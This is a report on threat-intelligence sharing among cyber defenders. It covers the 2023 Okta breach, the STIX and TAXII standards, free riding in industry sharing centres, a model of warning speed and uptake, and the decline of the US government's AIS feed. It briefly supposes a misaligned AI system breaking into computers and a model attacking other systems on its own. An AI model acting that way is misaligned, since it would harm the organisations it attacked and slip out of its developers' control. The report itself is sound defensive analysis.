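# Threat-intelligence sharing as a way to pool detection across defenders

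## How shared warnings could protect defenders who have not yet been attacked

Threat intelligence is information about attacks on computer systems, or about the attackers, that defenders can use to detect or block them. A bank that finds malicious software on its network can share the traces the software left, and other banks can search for the same traces or block them in advance. Sharing helps because no single defender can hold off every attack all the time, as Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) state in *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence*. Attackers reuse methods that work, so one victim's discovery may help thousands of organisations that the attacker has not reached yet.

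Most experience with such warnings concerns human attackers, but interest has since spread to misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. If such a system began breaking into computers, its first victims might be able to warn everyone else. As with warnings about human attackers, the warning might arrive too late, or defenders might not act on it.

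### The Okta breach of 2023

In the autumn of 2023, an attacker got into the customer-support system of Okta, a company whose software handles logins for other companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Okta had more than 18,400 business customers. When a customer had a technical problem, Okta's support staff might ask for a HAR file, a recording of what a web browser sends and receives. The recording can contain a session token, a string of characters that a website uses to recognise a user who has already logged in. Anyone who copies the token can act as that user without a password. The attacker downloaded these recordings and reused the tokens. Bradbury (2023) reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the attacker accessed 134 customers' files and hijacked five customers' sessions.

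The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September. On 2 October, an administrator at the security company BeyondTrust uploaded a recording at Okta's request, and within 30 minutes somebody was using the administrator's session from an address in Malaysia. BeyondTrust cut off the intruder, disabled a fake account the intruder had created, and told Okta the same day (BeyondTrust, 2023). On 3 October, BeyondTrust asked Okta's support staff to escalate the matter because the evidence pointed to a break-in at Okta itself.

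Okta was slow to believe that its own systems had been breached. Its investigators suspected that 1Password had fallen to malware or a phishing email, and its deputy security chief told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company did not at first trace BeyondTrust's alert to a breach at Okta. BeyondTrust's chief technology officer told Cybersecurity Dive that he "felt a little bit like a crazy person" while he waited.

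Opening a file through a support case creates one kind of log entry, and opening it directly from the Files tab, as the attacker did, creates another. Okta's staff spent 14 days looking at the first kind. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave them a network address that the attacker had used. They searched for the address, found the hijacked service account on 16 October and disabled it the next day.

On 18 October, 16 days after BeyondTrust's first warning, the attacker entered the systems of Cloudflare, a large internet-infrastructure company, with a token stolen from a Cloudflare support ticket. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare detected the intrusion itself and contacted Okta before Okta notified it. They also write that the attacker had access to Okta's support system until at least 18 October, a day later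 than in Okta's own account. Part of the difference may be that a stolen token can keep working after the thief loses access to the system it came from. Okta found more stolen files on 19 October and only then revoked the tokens in them.

If Okta had received the address on 2 October and taken four days to disable the account, as it later did, the attacker would have lost the account around 6 October, twelve days before the intrusion at Cloudflare. This is a guess, since Okta would still have had to take the warning seriously, and the attacker may already have copied Cloudflare's file by then. But BeyondTrust could also have warned Okta's other customers directly. Whatever Okta believed, they could have stopped uploading recordings that contained live tokens and checked their logs for strange sessions. BeyondTrust did not publish its list of the attacker's traces until 20 October, the day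 of Okta's public announcement.

A defender can receive a warning and still be breached. Cloudflare knew in October that the attacker had taken some of its credentials, and it set out to replace them. Out of thousands, it missed one token and three service accounts because staff wrongly thought they were unused. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) describes how an intruder began trying those credentials on 14 November and used them to reach the company's internal wiki, bug database and some of its source code.

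### What a warning contains

BeyondTrust's published list mixes two kinds of information that differ in how useful they remain once an attacker knows that defenders have them. The two network addresses on it are indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that a machine can match, such as a network address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Other entries describe an attack method, meaning the attacker's tools, steps and habits. One such entry is advice to look for Okta activity by a user who shows no sign of having logged in. That pattern would reveal a stolen session no matter which network address the attacker used.

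A warning can also concern a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can exploit. BeyondTrust's account describes something close to a vulnerability. BeyondTrust's rules for Okta's administrator console stopped the intruder, who then turned to Okta's programming interface, which applied fewer checks to a session cookie. A defender who learns of such a gap can close it before anyone exploits it, without knowing who the attacker is.

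All of this can travel by email or phone, and much of it does. Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body that passes warnings among organisations in one sector. Once an ISAC handles thousands of indicators, people can no longer copy them by hand from messages into firewalls, so the indicators need to be in a format that software can read.

The two main standards are STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which defines how to write a warning, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), which defines how computers exchange it. Both began as specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security. OASIS, the standards body that took them over, approved the current versions in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). STIX is based on JSON, a plain-text format that nearly all software can read (OASIS, 2021). The address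 that BeyondTrust gave Okta would fit in a STIX record of a few lines, containing a pattern to match, the date from which it is valid, a note on who may see it, and a link to the kind of attack. TAXII sends such records over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use, so a member's software can fetch new ones without anyone opening an email.

STIX can carry attack methods as well as indicators such as addresses and hashes. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attack methods called ATT&CK, and publishes *The ATT&CK Specification*, which maps each technique in the catalogue to a STIX object of the type "attack-pattern". A firewall can block an address as soon as it receives one, but somebody usually has to turn a described method into a detection rule that fits the local systems.

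Senders also want to control where a warning goes next. They usually do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST (2022), an international association of incident-response teams, standardises. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adopted version 2.0 in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. A recipient may pass a warning marked CLEAR to anyone, and one marked GREEN to the wider community. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) explains the tighter labels. AMBER allows sharing, on a need-to-know basis, inside the recipient's organisation and with those who depend on it for security information. AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation. RED limits it to the people in the original exchange, unless they have explicit permission to pass the warning on.

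These limits let companies report attacks more candidly, but the warnings reach fewer defenders. A company that reports an attack reveals something about its own weak points, and Mohaisen and colleagues point out that an adversary might belong to the sharing community. The fear is reasonable, since Prince and colleagues found that the intruder at Cloudflare had read internal tickets about the company's response to the Okta breach. But Mohaisen and colleagues also note that if a community warns only its most trusted members, an attacker can take over an outsider's unpatched machines and use them against those members.

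### What an attacker can cheaply change

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army. The security analyst David Bianco watched how defenders used the report's technical appendices and concluded that almost none used them well. Defenders were loading the long list of domain names into their detection systems but largely ignoring an appendix on the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013) ranks the things a defender can detect by how hard they are for an attacker to change. The table sets his six levels beside examples from the Okta breach and the intrusion at Cloudflare that followed it.

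| What the defender detects | What the attacker must do to escape | Example from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Alter a single bit of the file | Fingerprint of the program planted at Cloudflare |
| Network address | Switch to another server or proxy | The address BeyondTrust gave Okta |
| Domain name | Register and host a new one | The site that served the planted program |
| Other traces on a network or machine | Reconfigure or rebuild a tool | An outdated browser version in the logs |
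| Tool | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it | Sliver, a remote-control framework |
| Attack method | Learn a new way of working | A session that appears without a login |

Attackers can easily change the indicators at the bottom of the pyramid. A hash function gives a completely different result when any part of its input changes, so adding one null byte to a malicious file gets it past every defender who blocks it by hash. IP addresses are almost as easy to change, and attackers who route their traffic through an anonymous proxy may change address without noticing. At the top, once defenders can detect the use of stolen sessions, an attacker who relies on them has to find another way in.

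*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) builds on the same ranking, which defenders widely accept. Indicators at the lower levels are fragile but still useful, as *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains. This technical memorandum, RFC 9424, comes from the body that sets internet standards, and it uses "indicator" more broadly, to include methods too. An attacker who could change an address often doesn't bother, so a defender who fails to block it misses an easy chance. Paine and colleagues give the example of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences that criminals also use. Defenders can fingerprint its control servers and collect their addresses. The list needs constant refreshing, but in Paine and colleagues' experience of protecting public bodies, it still disrupts attacks.

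The pyramid doesn't show that attackers' methods are harder for a defender to work out than file hashes, and that they identify attacks less precisely. A hash matches one file and practically nothing else, while BeyondTrust's advice to look for administrators connecting through a proxy will also flag some honest administrators. Counts from AlienVault, an open sharing community, give a sense of the difference in effort. In January 2023 it held about 5.4 million file hashes of one common type and descriptions of 631 attacking groups.

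The events of 2023 fit both views. None of the addresses that Cloudflare listed after the November intrusion appears on BeyondTrust's October list, so blocking the October addresses would not have kept out the November traffic. Yet in October, Okta's staff finally found the attacker inside their systems by searching old logs for an address. Such a search can work even after an attacker changes addresses, because the earlier ones stay on record unless the attacker can tamper with the log.

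### A simple model of a shared warning

How much a warning helps depends on how often victims report attacks, how quickly the warning leads to protection, how many defenders act on it, and whether the protection still works against the next attack. The following model is an illustration created for this report, and its numbers are invented.

An attacker strikes N defenders in turn, at a rate of r per hour. Each victim notices the attack and reports it with probability q, the report rate, so the first report comes on average at strike number 1/q. From that strike it takes L hours, the delay, until protection works at the defenders who act on the warning, and in that time the attacker strikes another rL of them. Of the defenders still untouched, a share a (the uptake) receives the warning and acts on it. Their protection stops the attack with probability g, the transfer. A later strike therefore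 fails with probability ag and gets through with probability 1 − ag. The expected number of unprotected strikes is

$$H = \frac{1}{q} + rL + (1 - ag)\left(N - \frac{1}{q} - rL\right)$$

as long as 1/q + rL is below N. Otherwise the attacker finishes before the warning helps anybody, and all N are struck unprotected. (The formula puts an average in place of a random first report, which does little harm unless 1/q comes close to N.)

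Suppose there are 10,000 defenders, with a report rate of 2%, 100 strikes an hour, a delay of 24 hours, an uptake of one half and a transfer of 0.8. The first report comes at about the 50th strike, and 2,400 more strikes follow before protection takes effect. Each of the remaining 7,550 defenders has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of being saved, so 4,530 of them also fall victim, bringing the total to about 6,980.

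| Change to the starting case | Unprotected strikes, about |
|---|---|
| None | 6,980 |
| Delay falls from 24 hours to 15 minutes | 6,030 |
| Uptake rises from 0.5 to 0.95 | 4,260 |
| Both | 2,460 |
| Both, but transfer falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | 8,110 |

Speed alone is disappointing here. Making the warning almost a hundred times faster spares fewer than a thousand defenders, because half of them never act on it. Faster warnings and higher uptake also reinforce each other. Each hour of delay reduces the number of defenders spared by the product *rag*, which is 40 in the starting case and 76 once uptake has risen to 0.95. The last row illustrates the Pyramid of Pain. A nearly instant network whose warnings almost everyone acts on does worse than the slow network in the starting case if it distributes hashes and addresses that the attacker has already replaced.

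The order of importance depends on the attacker's pace, however. At 400 strikes an hour, a 24-hour delay lets the attacker reach 9,650 defenders before any protection works, and raising uptake to 0.95 still leaves about 9,730 unprotected strikes. Cutting the delay to 15 minutes, with uptake at 0.5, lowers that to about 6,060. Against an attacker that fast, other improvements help little until the delay shrinks. A 24-hour delay is not a pessimistic assumption. Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, found that the first attacker addresses tied to a severe flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit appeared in their sources 30 days after the flaw became public.

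The report rate matters least in this example. Doubling it to 4% moves the first report from the 50th strike to the 25th and saves about ten defenders. It would matter a great deal against an attacker hardly anyone notices. If only one victim in 5,000 reports the attack, the attacker will on average have struck half of the 10,000 defenders before the first warning.

In Okta's case, reporting was good but the delay was long. At least three customers had complained before Okta disabled the account, 18 days after 1Password's report. Very little of that delay came from transmitting the reports. Okta's staff spent the time doubting them and searching the wrong log entries, and a faster feed would not have fixed either problem.

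The model counts only the first report, but in practice independent reports from several victims make a warning more credible and fill in what the first victim missed. It assumes a constant rate of attack, though attackers slow down to hide or hurry once they know that defenders have found them. It treats all targets as equal, although a break-in at a company like Okta, which manages logins for many others, matters more than one at a small firm. It also assumes that the attacker targets one defender at a time and never changes plan, whereas an AI system might attack thousands at once or alter its methods as it goes. The same four quantities (report rate, delay, uptake and transfer) can be used to assess the real sharing systems in the following chapters, though few of them publish figures for more than one or two.

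## Industry sharing centres: who joins and who contributes

A company in BeyondTrust's position can send its warning to its industry's sharing centre, or ISAC, which can pass it on without naming the victim. The US centres originated in Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Clinton signed in May 1998. It covered essential systems such as power, banking and telephones. Private companies owned most of them, so the government encouraged industry to set up its own centre to collect and pass on warnings. Financial firms opened the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) in 1999. Nearly 30 sector organisations now belong to the National Council of ISACs, according to TechRadar's *Making the case for a unified threat intelligence model*.

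### One warning's path through a centre

Media OutReach's *More than 100 financial services firms hit with DDoS extortion attacks* (2021), a press release from FS-ISAC, describes the kind of campaign that an industry sharing centre is well placed to help with. Criminals sent notes to banks, insurers, exchanges and payment companies, threatening to disrupt their websites with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with more traffic than it can handle. They moved across Europe, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region and hit dozens of institutions within weeks.

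Suppose one of the early victims was a bank in Frankfurt. It sends FS-ISAC the text of the note and the addresses the flood came from. FS-ISAC writes an alert from what the bank submitted and, under its *Operating Rules*, sends it out without the bank's name. The alert's Traffic Light Protocol label determines whether members may share it outside the membership. Governments get the bank's information only if the bank agrees, according to FS-ISAC's *Incident Response*. A bank in São Paulo that reads the alert can arrange for its internet provider to filter out the flood before its own note arrives.

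Someone has to judge whether a report is worth sending out as an alert. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) for state and local governments. According to its *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, CIS analysts add context to incoming data, compare the data with what they already hold, and discard anything stale or inaccurate.

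All this takes time, but the criminals needed weeks to reach dozens of firms. Even an alert that took a day to write would have reached most of the targets before they did. FS-ISAC credits its members' sharing with reducing the campaign's impact. A centre has an interest in believing this, and a proper test would compare its members with similar firms outside it. Juan Carrasco, head of cybersecurity at Banco Falabella in Chile, gave a more specific example in comments that Enterprise Security Tech published alongside news of an FS-ISAC award. He said the bank had predicted and stopped an attack in Chile by watching attacks in Argentina and Brazil.

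### Members who share and members who only listen

FS-ISAC has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. These firms can all receive warnings, but the number that contribute them may be much smaller. The Retail & Hospitality ISAC (RH-ISAC), which serves shops, hotels, restaurants and casinos, publishes both numbers. It ended 2025 with 333 core members. Its *Year in Review 2025* (2026) reports that 96% of members engaged with the centre in some way and 59% shared intelligence, making nearly 20,000 shares in the year.

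If those percentages hold for the core members, about 196 companies shared and 137 did not. The companies that shared averaged about two shares a week, though a few large security teams probably account for much of the total. The count is also a poor measure of value, since a share might be a single file hash or a long analysis.

Some members contribute without deciding to, because MS-ISAC gets much of its data from equipment on its members' networks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in mid-2026 the centre was collecting data from about 400,000 devices with security software, thousands of users of a service that blocks harmful domains, and nearly 1,100 sensors that detect intrusions. A town with one of these sensors helps other members even if nobody there writes a report. But the centre then had 5,618 members, so at least four in five had no sensor.

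A member that only receives alerts isn't necessarily a problem. Sending an alert to one more town takes almost no extra effort, and the alert serves its purpose if the town acts on it. In the model from the previous chapter, uptake affected the outcome far more than the report rate did. A member does harm when it has seen something the others need and doesn't share it. This seems to be common, since TechRadar cites a survey in which 70% of respondents believed they could be doing more to collaborate and share.

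### Why a member might keep quiet

Suppose that ten banks belong to a centre and each has discovered a different attack. Reporting an attack costs a bank $20,000 in staff time, legal advice and the risk of embarrassment, and saves each of the other nine banks $5,000. In this invented example, the bank that reports bears the full cost while the others get the savings. The table shows one bank's gain or loss.

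| | The other nine report | The other nine stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The bank reports | +$25,000 | −$20,000 |
| The bank stays silent | +$45,000 | $0 |

The bank is $20,000 better off not reporting, whatever the others do. If all ten stay silent for this reason, which economists call free riding, nobody gains, although each would have been $25,000 better off if all had reported.

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) find the same temptation in a fuller model. Their firms choose how much to spend on security, and sharing lets each firm reach a given level of protection for less money. But unless something makes them keep to the agreement, each firm tries to free-ride on the others' spending, and the group spends too little. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They find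 that sharing and security spending reinforce each other in a model where firms compete for customers. Sharing is also more valuable in more competitive industries and for larger firms.

In the simple game, nobody shares, yet 59% of the retail centre's members do. One reason is that a member who reports an attack often gets help with it. Denise Anderson, head of the health sector's ISAC, gave an example at a 2026 conference (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). In 2012, while hackers linked to Iran were flooding the websites of large US banks, they took down a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared a name with a bigger one. Other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart. A bank that expects to need such help has a reason to contribute now.

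How much members share also depends on the threat, since they have more to gain from one another's reports when they fear an attack. FS-ISAC announced that sharing among its members rose by 60% between August 2020 and August 2021. *Supply chain and ransomware threats drove increase in cyber intelligence sharing* (Williams, 2021) links the rise to a wave of serious attacks.

Centres can also make reporting less risky. Protection against lawsuits helps, as does anonymity. In its *CERES Operating Rules*, FS-ISAC promises members of its forum for central banks and regulators that a submission will pose no competitive threat to them. But anonymity can also reduce sharing, because it hides contributors whose example might persuade others. Anderson recalled that in FS-ISAC's early days, institutions were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, and this discouraged others from sharing.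 Once members could see who was contributing, they contributed more.

### Making members contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), a non-profit through which security companies exchange intelligence, requires its members to contribute. Under such a rule, a bank that stayed silent in the game above would lose the other nine reports and end up with nothing, so it would do better to report and collect its $25,000.

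Trinity Cyber, a security company that has belonged to the alliance for more than a year, gives it several thousand indicators a week. In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, Brown (2026), its vice president of threat analysis, writes that the company receives other members' indicators in return, and research they have not yet published. He values the indicators mainly as leads, which become useful when another team connects them to something it has seen itself.

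The rule that members must contribute suits security companies, which gather indicators as part of their business and can use what they receive to protect all their customers. It would work badly for MS-ISAC, whose members include small local governments. A village with one part-time IT worker has little to contribute, and expelling it would leave it exposed without helping anyone else.

A contribution rule also encourages padding. Suppose a bank in the game can meet the requirement with a worthless report that costs $1,000 to write. It then gains $44,000, compared with $25,000 from an honest one. If the centre expels any bank it catches, padding saves the bank $19,000 but risks the $45,000 it gets from other members' reports. Honesty therefore pays only if the centre catches more than about 42% of worthless reports. With 100 banks, the threshold drops to about 4% because an expelled bank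 loses much more.

To catch padding, a centre has to measure quality. Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Free Riding*, propose scoring each member's indicators on four things:

- whether they are correct
- whether they concern threats that other members care about
- how much their details help to recognise an attack
- whether they add anything new

The scorer checks each indicator against a trusted reference collection. If a member assigns a file to a malware family, the scorer compares that label with the one in the collection. If the file is missing from the collection, a machine-learning model predicts its label from similar files. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues tried this on antivirus companies' labels for malicious files. The scores revealed poor contributors that a count of contributions could not identify.

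The volume of data a source supplies can be a misleading measure of its contribution. When MS-ISAC's analysts reviewed their sources in 2024, they found that some federal sources supplied over 35% of all incoming data, but on average less than 2% of that data was both unique and fit to share. CIS reports that removing or restricting such sources sharply reduced false alarms.

Scoring is least reliable for truly new attacks, when a warning would be especially valuable. The first report of such an attack has no match in the reference collection and may not closely resemble anything in it, so the model has little basis for a score. A centre that relied on the score alone could penalise the one member who had found something important. A human analyst might make the same mistake, as Okta's staff did, but can telephone the member and ask.

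### What happened when the Multi-State ISAC began to charge

For about 20 years, state and local governments belonged to MS-ISAC for free because the federal government helped pay for it. In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget. The rest of the federal money stopped that September, when CISA's agreement with CIS, which runs the centre, expired, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The government said the centre duplicated other federal programmes and that federal priorities had changed, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. CIS spent about $1 million a month to keep the services going, and introduced membership fees in June 2025.

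When its federal funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, about 70% fewer, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. Twenty-one states remained. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left because it judged membership a poor return on its money. John Gilligan, the head of CIS, called keeping almost half of the states a "huge success", given how little warning they had.

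A state can buy membership for all its local governments at once. Fifteen had done so by June, and NACo counted sixteen in the autumn. Many eligible towns and school districts had apparently not enrolled, even though their state had paid. The Texas membership alone is open to more than 6,000 public bodies, but all the statewide memberships together had added only 2,895 organisations by June.

Federal rules made matters worse for a time by barring states from spending their federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC services. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the government allowed states to buy individual services, but not a membership that bundled them. CIS has since announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that the grants can also pay for membership.

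CIS says its intelligence is as good as before. It has an incentive to say so because it now has to sell memberships, but the figures partly support the claim. Membership fell by 70%, while the number of sensors and protected devices that supply its data fell only slightly, so most of the members who left had probably been receiving intelligence without contributing data.

Losing listeners still does damage, because warnings are meant to protect them. If 70% of the defenders in the model's starting case stop receiving warnings, uptake falls from 50% to 15% and unprotected strikes rise from about 6,980 to about 9,100, an increase that no new sensor could offset.

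The real loss is probably smaller. CIS set up a free programme, MS-ISAC Connect, meant to let any public body see the centre's data. Carlos Kizzee, who runs strategy at MS-ISAC, told a county conference that the centre could not just let its old members go (Route Fifty, *‘It’s not over’*, 2026). By June, however, the centre had begun removing those that had neither paid nor cancelled, starting with the ones that used its services least. It also subsidised only 254 of its 1,592 smallest members. CIS's membership figures do not show the most important number, which is how many former members still read the alerts, let alone act on them.

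Large companies have less trouble paying. On 19 May 2026, AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC (C2 ISAC), due to start work in June. BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the eight companies' security chiefs make up its board. The industry already had a centre inside CISA, dating from 1984, but it also covers physical threats and natural disasters. Gal-Or and Ghose's model predicts the greatest benefit from sharing for groups like this one, made up of large rivals. The group is also small enough that members would soon notice if one of them never reported anything.

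### Faster alerts or more noise

With fewer staff, MS-ISAC has turned to automation, and other centres are considering how far to do the same. The centres had begun to automate before the recent advances in AI. After MS-ISAC redesigned its real-time indicator feeds, subscribers grew from a few hundred to more than 7,500. In 2023, FS-ISAC tried letting members' computers submit intelligence directly, which its *2023 Year in Review* presented as a way to share much larger volumes.

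AI could also take over some of the analysts' work. Anderson said that Health-ISAC was looking into whether AI could send out alerts faster and gather public information for its daily reports. But Pam Lindemoen, RH-ISAC's chief security officer, worried that faster alerts would turn into noise and that members would stop trusting their centres. She also worried that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody", the record of where information came from and who has handled it. Without that record, a member who receives an alarming claim cannot tell whether a colleague at another company saw the attack or a program inferred it. Lindemoen said she had seen no product on the market that people trusted.

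In the model, when an attacker strikes 100 defenders an hour, cutting the alert delay from 24 hours to 15 minutes brings no gain if the extra noise lowers uptake from 50% to 38%. That supports Lindemoen, at least at this rate of attack. At 400 an hour, the slow alert arrives after nearly everyone has been hit, and the fast one does better even if only 3% of members act on it. So a centre that is right not to rush its alerts about today's criminals could be far too slow for an automated attacker.

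In September 2026, CIS and OpenAI announced a pilot for state and local bodies to use OpenAI's technology to find security problems, check that they are real, decide which to fix first and get help fixing them (CIS, *Center for Internet Security Launches AI Cyber Defense Pilot*, 2026). The pilot will also produce guidance for others. If it works, small teams could act on more of the warnings they already receive, and they would need fewer warnings once they had closed their security gaps. CIS has not yet announced any results.

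### The dispute over a centre for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office to set up an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across all critical industries. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. The argument for it is that AI threats affect every sector. AI companies could compare what they see and brief the government, which could quickly warn everyone else about, say, a flaw in a widely used model. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the government wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group".

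IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the new body would duplicate existing centres. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, the existing centres exchange warnings through their national council, and each centre knows what its own sector needs. Attackers also use phishing and custom-made malware, and neither has its own ISAC. IT-ISAC adds that nothing now prevents the government from sharing any intelligence it has about AI threats.

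IT-ISAC has an interest in opposing a new centre, but its case is strong for attackers who use AI as a tool. Health-ISAC can tell a hospital how to stop a convincing fake email, whether a person or a program wrote it. The case is weaker for threats that begin inside an AI company, such as the theft of a model or a model that attacks other systems on its own. A handful of developers would hold the first evidence of these threats, and a hospital's or a bank's centre would not see it. Some centre therefore needs the developers as members. It may not have to be a new one, because developers could join IT-ISAC or rely on the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body.

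In February 2026 the proposal was still a draft memo moving through the government, with no launch date. Andersen called it "pre-decisional" and said officials wanted to avoid copying what private groups already did, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. A private organisation was already using the name AI ISAC and had appointed an executive director, whom the podcast Redefining CyberSecurity interviewed in 2024.

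In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software flaws that AI finds (The Straits Times, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). The White House also has an AI task force, but CISA, which has worked with the sharing centres longer than any other agency, has been absent from public discussions of it. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

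## The US government's automated indicator feed and the law behind it

Each sharing centre serves mainly one sector. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the US government started in March 2016, is the largest public attempt to pass indicators from machine to machine across all sectors. CISA runs it free of charge, and federal agencies, local governments, companies, sharing centres and foreign partners can all send and receive indicators through it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security to build such a channel. The Act also protects companies that share indicators from several kinds of legal risk.

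### How an indicator passes through AIS

Suppose a hospital finds that malware on one of its computers keeps contacting an unfamiliar domain. The hospital's software writes the domain into a STIX record and sends it to CISA over TAXII. All participants have used the same entry point since March 2022, when CISA introduced a new version, AIS 2.0. According to CISA, the hospital can check whether its record was formatted correctly and whether the record is awaiting human review.

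The Act requires both senders and the government to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. In a record of a phishing email, for example, other defenders need the address it came from but not the name of the person who opened it. CISA's software scans each record for anything that looks personal, and an analyst decides whether to delete what it finds.

CISA also gives each indicator an "opinion" score, using a method it describes in *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*. The score reflects whether other sources support the indicator, so a recipient can set a threshold and ignore anything below it. The scoring is fully automated, uses only machine-readable information, and does not consider the sender's reputation. This makes it quick, but as with the quality scores in the previous chapter, the first report of a new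 attack will have no support from other sources.

CISA then removes the hospital's name and publishes the record in one or more of three collections. One is for federal agencies, another for all participants, and the third for companies that have signed a closer collaboration agreement. Participants' computers fetch the record from there.

An ordinary record can go through this whole process without anyone looking at it, but an analyst has to review any record that may contain personal data or that comes from a secret source. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the department's Office of Inspector General, reports that no automatic link joined the top-secret system to the ordinary one at the time. Analysts received classified indicators by email, removed the secret parts and entered the rest by hand. The background often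 stayed classified, so recipients knew that a domain was dangerous but not why.

Indicators can be delayed further after they arrive. Many security products do not support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so staff cannot load the indicators straight into their tools. Small agencies and companies that want to contribute can also struggle with the format. They can describe an attack in an email but often lack the software and staff to turn the description into a record that AIS accepts.

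The designers of AIS deliberately chose volume and velocity over validation, on the grounds that recipients would check the indicators themselves anyway. OODA Loop's *Advancing cybersecurity through automated indicator sharing* (2016) quotes an explanation from the system's first year that "you can only ever get two out of three".

### Growth without much gain in quality

The inspector general has reviewed AIS every two years. The table combines figures from the 2020 audit and DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The indicator counts include "defensive measures", such as rules for blocking an attack.

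| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Very few participants contributed to the early growth. In 2017 only 2 of the 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA, and in 2018 only 9 of 252 did. At the retail sharing centre, 59% of members shared something in 2025. The gap is very large, though the comparison is a little unfair to AIS because all AIS contributors must submit machine-readable records.

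Companies also received only a small share of the indicators counted in the yearly totals. In 2018, AIS sent about 4 million indicators to federal agencies and about 408,000 to private organisations. The 408,000 were among the 4 million, so the yearly total counts them twice.

DHS OIG asked 17 participants about the indicators. Five called the programme effective or helpful, but eleven said the indicators lacked the context they needed to choose a response, and six had to add information from other sources. For example, a defender can't tell from a bare domain name which malicious program uses it, or whether the attacker abandoned it months ago. CISA had few people working on the problem, none of them full time on AIS, and the AIS manager spent only 20% of her time on it in 2018.

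Two years later the inspector general described much the same problems in *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). CISA claimed the number of indicators had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, but auditors could not confirm it. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and they showed the auditors two conflicting diagrams of how data moved through the archive. The table's figure of 12 million for 2020 comes from these unconfirmed numbers.

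Participants told DHS OIG that most indicators still lacked context and that some were wrong. The feed open to all participants had included harmless items, which set off false alarms, and CISA responded by improving the list of known safe items it filters out. Such errors make recipients slower to trust the next warning, which lowers uptake. AIS 2.0 was partly an attempt to fix these problems. It added the opinion score and new fields for context.

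### Why the feed collapsed

By 2022 AIS had 135 participants, down from 304 in 2020, and the number of indicators had fallen by 93%. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* describes the inspector general's 2024 audit of the decline. The auditors blamed CISA for having no plan to recruit and keep contributors. They also found that a key federal agency had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its system to AIS. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without giving a reason, and one major organisation learned of AIS only through its own research.

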